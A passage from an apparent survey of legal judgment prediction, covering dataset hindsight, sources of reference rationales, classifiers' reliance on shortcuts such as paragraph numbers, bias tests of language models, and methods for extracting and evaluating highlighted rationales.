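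This left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. A program that always predicted a violation would be right about 91% of the time, so the researchers used a balanced subset for their experiments, with 1,573 cases of each kind. Because of this balancing, the classifier's probabilities no longer reflect how often the Court finds a violation. The label records only whether the Court found at least one violation.

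### Classifying finished judgments and forecasting new ones

A dataset's input text can be unsuitable for prediction even when its labels are correct. Medvedeva and McBride consider CAIL2018, LexGLUE and ILDC of little or no help in predicting future judgments, because courts write the facts section with the decision in mind. Testing on newer cases does not solve this. In the second stage of the Chinese competition, Zhong and colleagues tested the entries on 35,922 documents collected after the teams had finalised their models. The teams could not have seen those cases, but each document was still a court's account of a case it had already decided.

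ILDC's input includes even the judge's discussion of the arguments and precedents, and leaves out only the ending. Malik and colleagues report that their best model predicted 78% of outcomes correctly, and that five legal experts averaged 94% on a sample of 56 cases. These figures measure how well a reader can guess a judge's conclusion after reading most of the reasoning. A model that highlights a sentence of that reasoning might impress a lawyer, but the papers for an undecided case contain no such sentence.

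Medvedeva and colleagues measured how much difference the timing makes. When the ECtHR asks a government to respond to an application, it often publishes a summary of the applicant's account together with its questions to the government. This document, called a communicated case, can appear years before the judgment. The researchers trained the same types of model twice on the same set of cases, first with the facts from the Court's final decision and then with the communicated case. They trained on earlier years and tested on a later one. The macro-F1 scores below are for a neural model that reads each fact separately and then combines them:

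| Year of the tested decisions | Classifying, from the final facts | Forecasting, from the communicated case |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Forecasting was much harder than classification in every year except 2020, when the classification score fell from 0.92 to 0.56. The researchers could not explain the fall by the length of the cases, their vocabulary or the mix of countries, so they treated the year as an anomaly. That is a little unsatisfying, because such a large fall suggests that the classifier depended on something in the earlier texts unrelated to the law.

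The gap in the other years has at least two possible explanations. One is hindsight, if the Court describes the facts in a way that fits its ruling. The other is that a communicated case gives only the applicant's side, while the final facts also include the state's, so the forecaster has less information. Medvedeva and colleagues ruled out a third explanation, the greater length of the final facts, by shortening them for a simpler model, whose scores barely changed. They favour hindsight, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of lacking the state's account. Their non-violation cases also include inadmissible applications, so differences in how the Court drafts its decisions and its judgments could have made classification easier.

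One detail of the method should worry anyone who hopes to learn legal reasons from the higher scores. The neural model read only the opening words of the first eight facts in each case. By the researchers' own account, the first facts are usually about procedure and the applicant's background, while those nearer the end have more to do with the alleged violation. So the model reached 0.92 without seeing much of what a lawyer would look at first. (What classifiers use instead is a question in its own right.)

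In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate forecasting with Indian cases by giving language models only what a court has before it when it decides. A separate program sorted the sentences of ILDC judgments by role, such as fact, argument or precedent, and the researchers then added one kind of material at a time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the strongest model overall, had an F1 score of 0.695 from the facts alone. Adding statutes and precedents made almost no difference (0.696). Adding lower-court rulings raised the score to 0.717, and the lawyers' arguments raised it to 0.737.

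This only simulates forecasting, because every sentence still came from a finished judgment. The judge had chosen which facts to recount and which precedents to cite, so all the inputs contain some hindsight. Nigam and colleagues also conclude that language models have yet to match the 94% that legal experts achieved. But the comparison is unfair to the models, because the experts had read everything except the ending, while the models saw only selected parts. The study does suggest that facts alone are a weak basis for predicting the outcome of an appeal. A lawyer would expect this, since appeals often depend on whether the lower court applied the law correctly.

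Medvedeva and McBride found 12 papers that used suitable data, only seven of which relied on text. The 12 papers reported scores between 56% and 79%, while some studies of finished judgments reported 98% or 99%. Medvedeva and McBride argue that the most reliable test would be to collect documents from pending cases, record the predictions and wait for the courts to decide. This would be slow, but the rationales would come from text that no judge had shaped to fit the result.

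### Where the reference rationales come from

Researchers measure plausibility at scale by comparing the passages a model highlights with reference rationales. These rationales come from several sources, which record quite different things.

The easiest rationales to collect come from the court itself. ECtHR judges often cite numbered paragraphs when they give their reasons, and Chalkidis and colleagues extracted these references automatically for all of their roughly 11,000 cases. These rationales are called silver because no expert has checked them. On average they cover 24% of the paragraphs in a training case and 31% in a test case. Their main advantage is that the judges who decided the case chose the paragraphs. But a judge may cite a paragraph as background, or to summarise an argument before rejecting it, and may rely on a fact without citing its paragraph. A model that matches the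 silver rationale has therefore found paragraphs the Court discussed, but may not have used them as the Court did.

For 50 of the test cases, a legal expert also marked the paragraphs that supported the applicant's allegations. These gold rationales are more deliberate, but because only one expert marked them, we can't tell whether another would have chosen the same paragraphs. They also include only support for the allegations, so a paragraph in which the government disproves the applicant's story might decide the case and still not belong in them.

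Malik and colleagues asked five people, a law professor and his students, to predict the outcome of the same 56 Indian cases and mark the sentences that explained it. With five sets of marks, researchers can measure how far lawyers disagree about reasons. Pairs of experts agreed on the outcome in 86% to 95% of cases. The experts also ranked the sentences they chose, putting first those that led immediately to the decision, then those that contributed to it, then those that showed disagreement with a lower court. Essential facts that did not lead directly to the decision ranked fourth or lower. The top-ranked sentences are therefore likely to be the judge's own reasoning, which a model that sees only the facts could never highlight. If such a model scores low against these marks, the reason might be its limited input more than the model itself.

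The Japanese dataset covers torts, which are wrongs for which one person can sue another. Most of the cases concern defamation or invasion of privacy, and the rationales come from the dispute between the parties. For each disputed act, such as a social media post, annotators marked the facts both sides accepted, each side's arguments, and whether the court accepted each argument. The 3,477 judgments yielded 7,978 decisions on disputed acts and 59,697 arguments. The courts accepted 51.0% of the arguments.

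The 41 annotators were nine practising lawyers, 22 law school graduates and ten undergraduates preparing for the bar exam. Only one person annotated each judgment in the final dataset. In an earlier trial, five annotators marked the same 25 judgments, and Yamada and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two people. Alpha was 0.63 for whether the court had accepted an argument, but only 0.43 for which decision an argument belonged to. The second score was low partly because disagreements about where passages began and ended carried over into this step.

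This design comes closest to the duty in Ruiz Torija to answer decisive arguments, because it labels losing arguments too. In a Japanese-style version of the phone case, the dataset would record whether the court believed the accused's claim that the push was accidental, but not why. A model could learn that courts usually reject such claims without learning what would make one credible.

Yamada and colleagues trained models to predict which arguments the court accepted and whether it found a tort. The best accuracy was 0.674 for the arguments and 0.683 for the torts, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing on each. Models trained on the two tasks together generally did better than models trained on only one. The researchers think this resembles how lawyers move back and forth between the arguments and the conclusion.

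The researchers then gave models the arguments that the court had accepted, and accuracy on torts rose to 0.88. A simple model did equally well when given only the year, the court and the share of each type of argument that the court had accepted, instead of the text. So most of the difficulty lies in predicting who will win the individual arguments, which largely determine the outcome. Nobody knows before a judgment which arguments the court will accept, and when the researchers used predicted acceptances, accuracy fell back to 0.673 at best.

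Three law professors and a practising lawyer, all co-authors of the study, examined 60 cases that all four of the leading models had got wrong. They saw the same input as the models and could look up the original judgment. They said that even an expert could not predict the outcome of 23 cases from that input, and they felt confident about only four. Essential information was missing in 35 of the 60. Japanese judgments often refer to evidence in separate documents that are not public, and in medical cases the details of the treatment and the expert opinions may appear only there. No method of highlighting could have recovered the decisive facts in those 35 cases, because they were not in the text.

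## What do the classifiers rely on when they predict?

A classifier returns a prediction for every case, even when the text omits the decisive facts, and its accuracy does not show what it used instead. Sometimes it used a shortcut, which is the main safety reason for wanting a rationale. A lawyer who could see that a prediction depended on how a court laid out its documents would know to disregard it.

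### Paragraph numbers and the word "represented"

The best-documented shortcuts are in the 2019 ECtHR dataset, where most cases labelled "non-violation" are really inadmissible applications. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* explains how the layout of the documents gave these cases away. In an admissible case, a section on procedure comes before the facts and introduces the applicant and any lawyer. The dataset leaves that section out, so the facts begin at a later paragraph number. In an inadmissible case, the facts section itself usually opens with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation, and the numbering starts lower. The two labels therefore look different before anyone reads about the dispute:

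| In the training cases | Violation | Non-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Texts containing "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 |

The researchers trained a neural classifier on these texts that reached a macro-F1 of 81.2 out of 100. When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 51.2, roughly what tossing a coin would achieve. They then trained a second classifier on texts without the numbers, and it scored 82.7. The first classifier had therefore come to depend on the numbers because they were available, although a good score did not require them.

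The second classifier's score does not show that it learned any law. The researchers inserted the word "represented" into the facts of cases where the Court had found a violation, and trained classifiers switched their prediction to non-violation. The researchers do not report how often this happened. A faithful rationale would have highlighted the word, but a lawyer who did not know how the dataset was built might have concluded that the Court is harder on applicants who have lawyers.

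Length is a worse problem for highlighting. A classifier can use the fact that a text is short, but no selection of words or paragraphs can show this, because shortness is a property of the whole text.

The LexGLUE version of the data contains only admissible cases, which removes clues about admissibility, but a classifier can still do well by recognising the topic of a complaint. In the training set, the Court found a violation in 85.5% of cases where the applicant alleged a breach of Article 6 (fair trials), but in only 30.6% of cases where the applicant alleged a breach of Article 14 (discrimination).

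### Training a classifier to ignore a shortcut

The researchers' remedy has two stages, and the first is to find the suspicious words. They trained decision trees, which are simple models that predict the outcome through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "represented" appears in the text. Each tree was at most three questions deep. They noted which words the trees used, deleted those words and trained new trees to find the next most predictive ones. After filtering out rare words, they gave the list to a co-author who is an expert on the ECtHR, and she marked the legally irrelevant ones. This takes much less of an expert's time than annotating whole cases.

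For predicting whether there was any violation, she rejected eight words, including "represented", "national", "mr" and "lawyer". Her choices for the other tasks are more debatable. She counted a word as relevant only if it could enter legal reasoning on its own, and she rejected "religious" because restrictions connected with religion can arise under several articles. For predicting which articles the state had violated, she also rejected "arrested" and "detained", but detention seems relevant to that task because one of those articles protects the right to liberty.

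The second stage, adversarial training, discourages the classifier from using the rejected words. One part of the classifier, the encoder, turns the text into numbers, and another part predicts the outcome from them. The researchers added further predictors, called discriminators, which try to work out three things from the same numbers: which state the complaint is against, how long the text is, and which rejected words it contains. Each discriminator learns to do this as well as it can. The encoder learns to help the outcome predictor while hindering the discriminators, which means minimising

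L(outcome) − Σ λₖ L(k)

where L(outcome) is the error in predicting the outcome, L(k) is the error of discriminator k, and λₖ sets how much that discriminator counts.

A gradient reversal layer allows all the parts to be trained together. Training adjusts a neural network using gradients, which are correction signals sent backwards from its errors. The reversal layer, placed between the encoder and the discriminators, passes the encoder's numbers forward unchanged but multiplies the returning gradients by −λ. A correction that would have made "represented" easier for a discriminator to detect therefore makes it harder. If the method works perfectly, the encoder's numbers contain no information about whether the word was in the text, so the outcome predictor cannot use the word.

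To see whether this brought the classifier closer to a lawyer's view, the researchers scored each paragraph by its contribution to the prediction, using a technique called integrated gradients. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs in a case, they took the classifier's ten highest-scoring paragraphs and counted how many matched. These are the average matches over 50 cases, for predicting violated articles:

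| Paragraphs chosen by | Match with the expert's marks |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 36.7% |
| Original classifier | 40.1% |
| Classifier trained without paragraph numbers | 41.9% |
| Same, with adversarial training against all three kinds of shortcut | 46.0% |

The gain is modest, from about three percentage points above random choice for the original classifier to about nine for the final one. Macro-F1 hardly changed, going from 58.8 to 58.1. A classifier can therefore move somewhat closer to an expert's view of a case with almost no effect on its score, and someone choosing between these two by score alone would have no reason to prefer the final one.

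The expert also rated highlights for 40 cases on a scale from −2 to 2. Her average rating for whether the highlighted words were enough to support the prediction rose from 0.15 to 0.55 with adversarial training. Her rating for how well the highlights avoided irrelevant words rose less, from 0.48 to 0.63.

More than half of the classifier's top paragraphs still differed from the expert's. The researchers suspect that the classifier had partly switched to other shortcuts that their method did not find, and they expect such shortcuts to become harder even for experts to recognise. The comparison also relied on one expert's marks, which may explain some of the gap. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

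### Hiding passages and swapping courts

*Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) looked for similar problems in appeals to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The full dataset has 85,000 cases in German, French and Italian, and the court dismissed more than three-quarters of them. For 108 cases, split evenly across languages and outcomes, two law students and a lawyer marked which parts of the facts supported the judgment and which opposed it. Earlier datasets of this kind marked only the supporting parts. The annotators could read the whole ruling, because the same fact can count for or against a result depending on how the court interprets it.

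The researchers then hid one to four sentences at a time in 74 of these cases and checked how the classifier's confidence changed. If hiding a passage lowered the confidence, they counted the passage as supporting the prediction, and if it raised the confidence, as opposing it. They compared the results with the experts' marks for classifiers trained in six different ways. The table adds, for comparison, a calculation of what a coin toss between "supporting" and "opposing" would score:

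| F1 score (out of 100) | Supporting: classifiers | Supporting: coin toss | Opposing: classifiers | Opposing: coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 15–27 | 16 | 2.0–3.8 | 3.1 |
| French | 40–49 | 44 | 1.4–2.0 | 2.0 |
| Italian | 11–20 | 4 | 0.5–1.0 | 1.3 |

The French scores are much higher than the others mostly because supporting passages made up 39% of the French tests, against 10% of the German and 2% of the Italian. The classifiers could pick out supporting passages to some extent, most clearly in Italian. For opposing passages they did about as well as chance or worse, but these made up no more than 1.6% of the tests in any language, so a low score was almost inevitable. The scoring method was also harsh, because a neutral passage counted as neutral only if hiding it left the confidence exactly the same. Santosh and colleagues themselves call for a measure that takes the size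 of the change into account.

Even so, the weak result on opposing passages matters, because a court has to answer the losing side's decisive arguments, and a classifier that cannot identify which facts count against its prediction does not help a judge do that.

Better predictions did not always come with better explanations. When the researchers added machine-translated cases to the training data of a classifier that covered all three languages, its macro-F1 on German cases rose from 68.7 to 70.6, but its score for finding supporting passages fell from 27 to 22.

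In a second test, the researchers took the facts of appeals and replaced the name of the court that made the earlier decision with the names of other lower courts, producing just over 1,000 altered texts. The name should not matter, and it takes up about seven words in a text that averages 350, yet swapping it moved the average confidence by 1 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the classifier, the language and the direction of the change. The swaps seldom changed the prediction itself. Depending on the classifier and language, between 0.1% and 4.9% of them turned an approval into a dismissal, and the range for the reverse was similar. For German texts, the inserted names tended to push predictions towards dismissal.

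These effects are small, and most appellants would get the same prediction whichever court they came from. But the affected cases are probably the close ones, where someone might most want a prediction. The facts of the dispute are identical in both versions, so they could not explain to an appellant why the prediction changed.

### Tests in which the true rule is known

With real judgments, it is hard to prove that a classifier has missed part of the law, because nobody has a complete statement of the rule the courts applied. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this problem by inventing a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

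1. be of pensionable age, then 60 for women and 65 for men;
2. have paid contributions in four of the last five years;
3. be married to the patient;
4. not be absent from the UK;
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital;
6. live within a set distance of the hospital if the spouse was an in-patient, or beyond it if an out-patient.

A computer program generated 2,400 training cases with 64 inputs each, 52 of which were irrelevant. Half the claimants were entitled to the benefit. The program split the other half equally among the conditions for entitlement, made each claimant fail the assigned condition, and filled in the remaining details at random. Three neural networks trained on these cases classified about 99% of new cases correctly.

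Bench-Capon then tested one condition at a time, varying a claimant's age or distance while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. All three networks ignored the distance rule. Two also ignored age, so they would have awarded the benefit to a child who met the other conditions. The third applied the age rule very imprecisely.

The distribution of the cases explains this. Suppose a network checks only four of the six conditions. Of the 1,200 ineligible claimants, 800 were designed to fail one of those four, so the network rejects them. The other 400 were designed to fail one of the two conditions it ignores, but their remaining details are random, so each also has about a 50% chance of failing each of the four. Only about 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 pass all four. The network therefore makes about 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of 99%. When the ineligible claimants failed only one condition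 each, the networks' accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%.

After training on such near misses, two of the three networks improved to about 98% on near misses and used both age and distance, though the pension age they learned was still about 45 for women and 50 for men. The third network never learned the task properly. The two that improved still scored about 99% on the original test cases, so ordinary accuracy could not distinguish the better networks from the worse ones.

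In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software. Their networks also scored about 99% on ordinary cases, but only 50%, no better than guessing, on cases that depended on the distance rule. With 50,000 training cases, accuracy rose to 99.8% on ordinary cases but only to about 65% on the distance rule. After training on 50,000 near misses instead, even the simplest network scored 97% on that rule.

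Steging and colleagues found the same weakness with a real rule, the Dutch law on when someone must pay for damage caused by a wrongful act. They reduced it to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on every possible case learned the rule perfectly or almost perfectly. Networks trained on 500 examples, which covered about a third of the possible cases, scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests. These networks scored 91% to 94% on cases that depended on imputability, the condition that the law can attribute the act to the person who did it. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored almost as well, because 87.5% of those cases satisfied the condition. The researchers conclude that the networks largely ignored imputability.

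They turn this into a general method. Once a model is accurate enough to be worth examining, experts write test cases that each depend on one element of the rule, and the researchers check the model's answers. For the phone case, one set of tests would describe clear thefts that involved a plainly accidental push. A classifier that still predicted robbery would not have learned that the force must be deliberate.

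Unlike highlighting, such tests can show that a network ignores part of a rule. Suppose a method highlights a pensioner's marriage certificate and bank balance. The highlight may be faithful, and a lawyer would agree that both are relevant, but it does not show that the network never considers the distance to the hospital. A reviewer would notice the omission only if they already knew the rule and checked the highlight against it.

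These experiments used small networks and neat lists of facts, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how a large language model would read a judgment. But the problem with the data carries over. If almost every accused person in the training cases was convicted, as in the Chinese data, a model can score well while ignoring whatever separates a conviction from an acquittal. Bench-Capon thought real benefit claims might be more instructive than random ones, because people with no chance of qualifying seldom apply, but he noted that nobody could be sure of this without already knowing the conditions for qualifying.

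### Language models and irrelevant facts

Language models learn from far more than court decisions, so they might have some understanding of which facts matter. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this. The researchers altered one detail at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, producing 177,100 versions of the facts. The details covered 65 attributes that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each attribute, legal experts excluded crimes where it could properly matter, such as bribery for occupation. The researchers then asked 16 language models to decide each version.

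On average, changing an attribute changed the models' answers in more than 15% of the judgments. Some of this is noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently even at its least random setting. To find consistent bias, the researchers compared the sentences each model gave to different versions of the same case and tested whether there were more statistically significant effects than expected by chance. There were for 14 of the 15 models tested at the least random setting. When sex made a difference, the models were generally more lenient towards women, and when household registration did, they tended to give longer sentences to people registered in rural areas. The level of the court was among the attributes with the most bias.

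Most of these models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering. Newer ones might do better, but neither newer nor larger models in Hu and colleagues' sample showed less bias, and the DeepSeek reasoning model they tested was not significantly fairer.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases. The evidence stayed the same while the defendant's background changed. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose background was opposite to their own and more lenient on those who resembled them. This is weaker evidence about prediction, because the instructions gave each juror a political outlook and a life story, and a model that played a partisan juror may simply have been following them. The study is more relevant to lawyers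 who use such simulations to rehearse a trial, as Wu reports some have begun to do.

Irrelevant text can affect a model's answers even when it doesn't concern anyone's identity. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) surrounded multiple-choice legal questions with scenic descriptions, to imitate people without lawyers who include legally irrelevant details. All the models tested came from OpenAI, but some handled the added text better than others, and the same change sometimes had opposite effects on different models. A court that checked one model for this weakness could not assume that the next version would behave the same way.

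A model that gave everyone the same sentence would pass all these tests. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for also testing whether predictions change when they should. In the phone case, changing the nationality of the accused should not affect the prediction, but changing fact 5 from a denial to a confession should move it towards robbery. When the researchers altered legally important facts in Chinese criminal cases, GPT-5.2 alone often failed to change its answer, scoring 0.74, where 1 would mean that it did so every time. The score rose to 0.84 with their own system, LexGuard, which checks the model's proposals against a formal version of the statutes. GPT-5.2 alone was also easily misled by legally irrelevant additions designed to manipulate the conclusion.

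### What if courts respond to the same features?

Human judges respond to irrelevant facts too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research finding that more attractive defendants received milder outcomes and that judges were less likely to approve an asylum claim after approving the previous one. If courts behave this way, a model that relies on such features may be predicting their decisions correctly.

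Some evidence supports this. The biases that Hu and colleagues found tend to match those that earlier research found in real courts, including the penalty for rural registration. The models whose sentences were closest to the real ones also showed more bias. In *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026) used 13,937 UK Employment Tribunal decisions to test whether knowing who the judge is improves prediction. Adding this information to the input of a fine-tuned language model raised its macro-F1 from 57.2 to 60.1, but they trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

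Neither result is conclusive. The predicted sentences in the Chinese study were wrong by more than five years on average, so even the more accurate models may not have been close to reproducing what courts do. Some models' predictions also changed with sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments seldom mention, so that bias probably came from elsewhere in their training. In the tribunal study, a judge's name may improve predictions because judges hear different kinds of cases. A judge who mostly handles claims that the employer never answered will often find for the claimant, even if that judge is no more sympathetic to employees than others are. The facts also come from finished judgments, so the name may help a model interpret how that judge writes.

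The reply fails completely for the ECtHR shortcuts. The paragraph numbers depend on which kind of document the Court went on to write, so they would not be available to anyone predicting a pending case. The Court also does not reject applications because those numbers are low. The Swiss court names are less clear-cut, because some lower courts may make more mistakes than others. If so, the name would help predict whether an appeal succeeds, but it would not be a reason to allow a particular appeal, because the appeal court has to find a mistake in the decision it is reviewing.

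Whether a correct prediction of bias is useful depends on who receives it. A lawyer advising a client on whether to settle would want to know that the court tends to be hard on people like the client, and a researcher could use the same model to look for discrimination. But a judge who relied on the prediction would repeat the discrimination in a new case. All three would need a rationale that showed which feature the model relied on, but only the judge would have to disregard that feature.

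A model trained on past decisions does not copy every failing of the judges who made them. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, a model trained to imitate judges' bail decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. One plausible reason is that quirks that vary from judge to judge or from day to day partly cancel out when a model learns from thousands of decisions. A prejudice that most judges share would not cancel out, because it pushes decisions in the same direction.

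## How are highlighted rationales produced, and how is their faithfulness measured?

Highlighting is the usual way to show which features a prediction depended on. Most methods give each word, sentence or paragraph an importance score and highlight the parts with the highest scores. The methods differ in how they get the scores and in whether they change the classifier.

Post-hoc methods explain a finished classifier without changing it. The explanation comes from a separate calculation, so it can be wrong about the classifier. Other methods build a classifier that must select some passages and classify the case from those alone. In principle, this gives a stronger guarantee of faithfulness. But such models are harder to train and often less accurate, according to *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021). They also cannot explain a classifier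 that a court has already bought.

### Attention weights

Many neural classifiers already contain something that looks like an importance score. An attention layer gives each part of the text a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and represents the whole document as a weighted sum:

document = Σ αₜhₜ

Here hₜ is the list of numbers that represents part t. A large weight does not necessarily mean that the classifier relied on that part.

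Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that it is usually a mistake to treat attention weights as an explanation of a model's prediction. If the weights explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Neither held consistently. On a set of film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure was only about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one negative review, the attention weights highlighted the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. The weights alone therefore cannot establish that "waste" was responsible for the prediction.

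A likely reason is that the network mixes information from different words before it weights them, so the numbers for "was" may already contain information about "waste". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) also suggests this explanation. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected that Jain and Wallace had swapped the weights one text at a time, in a network whose other parts had learned to work with the original ones. They instead trained whole new models to make similar predictions with different weights. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than the swapped ones had, and were mostly less useful. When used to guide a simple network that saw one word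 at a time, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.905 on film reviews and the alternatives only 0.700. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention provides an explanation, though not the only possible one. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a position in between, calling attention a noisy and by no means fail-safe indicator of importance.

This defence of attention is fairly weak for a reviewer, who needs to know whether a particular prediction depended on the highlighted words. The defence suggests only that the weights carry information about which words are useful for a task.

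Legal researchers still use attention. The classifier in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* computes separate weights for each statute and highlights the sentences with the largest weights. It largely avoids the mixing problem because it turns each sentence into numbers separately before weighting it. The researchers also checked how the predictions changed when they removed the highest-weighted sentences. But processing sentences separately and ignoring their order loses information a lawyer would use. In the phone case, someone who read fact 4 alone could not tell who "he" was, or whether the push came before or after the taking.

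### Gradients and deletions

Gradient methods measure how strongly the classifier's output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. The plain gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the actual text, where a classifier that is already certain may hardly respond at all. Integrated gradients therefore starts from an uninformative baseline, often a text made up entirely of padding, the filler symbol that brings short texts up to a standard length. It moves in small steps from the baseline to the real text and adds up the gradients along the way:

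score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

F is the classifier's output, x is the set of numbers representing the text, b is the set representing the baseline, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. A word's score is the sum of the scores for its numbers, and the word scores add up to F(x) − F(b). If the classifier's confidence in robbery is 0.90 on the six facts and 0.50 on the padding used as a baseline, the method divides the difference of 0.40 among the words. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, applied this method to ECtHR cases and summed the word scores in each paragraph to find the most important paragraphs.

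Perturbation methods change the text and record how the output changes, so they don't require access to the classifier's internals. Occlusion deletes one part at a time, as in the experiment on Swiss appeals. LIME deletes many random combinations of words and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. The weights become the scores. Shapley value sampling, one of the calculations associated with the popular tool SHAP, adds the parts to an empty text in random order, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages each part's effect over many orders.

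These methods can disagree about the same classifier. Suppose a classifier gives robbery a probability of 0.9 whenever the text mentions a push, and 0.5 otherwise. Facts 4 and 5 of the phone case both mention the push. Occlusion gives both facts a score of zero, because deleting either one leaves the other. Shapley sampling credits the full 0.4 increase to whichever fact comes first in each random order, so each fact averages 0.2. Facts sections often mention the same event more than once, and a reviewer who saw only the occlusion scores might conclude that the push did not matter.

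The scores also depend on which outcomes the method compares. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish three outcomes for each article: violated, alleged but not violated, and never alleged. They used a contrastive method to look for paragraphs that separated two of these outcomes, such as a violation from a failed allegation. In the phone case, a contrast between robbery and theft would pick out fact 4 and leave out fact 3, since both charges require a taking. That rationale would suit a defence lawyer seeking a reduced charge, but it would be incomplete for the prosecution, which must prove every element of robbery, including the taking.

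### Searching for the best passage

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, treat highlighting as an optimisation problem. Their post-hoc method, MaRC, gives each word a mask value λ between 0 and 1 and uses it to blend the text x with padding b:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)b

A value of 1 keeps the word, 0 replaces it with padding, and 0.5 produces numbers halfway between the two. Reversing the values gives the complement x̃ᶜ, which keeps whatever x̃ hides. MaRC leaves the classifier fixed and adjusts the mask step by step to minimise

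−log p(c | x̃) + log p(c | x̃ᶜ) + α(mean of λ)² − β(mean of log σ)

The first two terms favour a mask if the words it keeps make class c likely and the words it hides make c unlikely. The term with α penalises long highlights. The term with β favours connected passages. Each word's mask value depends partly on its neighbours, and σ sets how far a word's influence spreads. Finding the mask for one text takes hundreds of runs of the classifier, or two to three minutes.

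Chrysostomou and Aletras start from the observation that no scoring method is best for every text. Their method, ISR (short for instance-specific rationale extraction), chooses one separately for each document:

1. Score the words with several methods, such as attention, integrated gradients and LIME.
2. Use each set of scores to form candidate highlights of different lengths, either as scattered words or as one continuous passage.
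3. Mask each candidate and measure how far the classifier's output moves.
4. Keep the candidate that moves it most.

A fixed rule like this removes the temptation to try several methods and show whichever highlight looks most respectable. However, Chrysostomou and Aletras mainly use Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the prediction changes, and it ignores the direction of the change. If masking the accused's denial raised the predicted probability of robbery from 0.85 to 0.99, the increase would count in favour of highlighting the denial as a ground for predicting robbery.

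Namazov and colleagues adapted both methods to ECtHR cases. Because a legal decision rarely rests on a single passage, they let ISR select several passages per case, each at least five tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They also made MaRC explain the label the classifier predicted. The original version explained the correct label, which nobody knows when a system is in use.

### A model that must select its paragraphs

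Chalkidis and colleagues chose to constrain the classifier. Their model predicts which Convention articles an applicant alleges, and it has to do so from a limited selection of paragraphs. After the layers that adjust each paragraph's numbers in the light of the others, the model makes two versions of every paragraph. It uses one, Kᵢ, for classification and the other to compute a selection score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the mask value zᵢ is 1 and the model selects the paragraph. Otherwise zᵢ is 0. The document then becomes

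D = maxpool(z₁K₁, …, z_N K_N)

where max-pooling keeps the largest value at each position in the lists. Multiplying by zero blanks out the paragraphs that the model did not select, and a final layer turns D into a probability for each of the 40 articles. The yes-or-no cut-off would block the correction signals that training depends on, so they bypass it and go straight to the selection scores.

Nothing so far stops the model from selecting every paragraph. The researchers therefore added penalties, called losses, to the quantity that training minimises. The sparsity loss controls how much the model selects:

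L(sparsity) = |T − (1/N) Σ zᵢ|

N is the number of paragraphs, and T is the target share, set at 0.3 to match the share of paragraphs that the Court cites. In the phone case, the penalty would be 0.03 for selecting two of the six facts and 0.7 for selecting all six.

The comprehensiveness loss is meant to stop the model from leaving important paragraphs out:

L(comprehensiveness) = max(0, L(selected) − L(rest) + h)

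L(selected) is the classification error when the model uses the selected paragraphs, and L(rest) is the error when it uses all the others. The penalty is zero only if L(rest) exceeds L(selected) by at least the margin h. This penalty is part of training and is separate from the measure of the same name. A single margin is hard to set for 40 articles that differ greatly in difficulty, so the researchers also tried variants that compare probabilities or penalise similarity between the two resulting versions of D.

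Beating the leftovers is a low bar, though. Suppose the model selects facts 1 and 4 in the phone case. These might do better than the other four facts, while facts 3 and 4 would do better still. The singularity loss, which Chalkidis and colleagues introduced, therefore compares the selection z with a random selection zʳ of about the target size, drawn afresh each time the model sees the case. The best-performing version is

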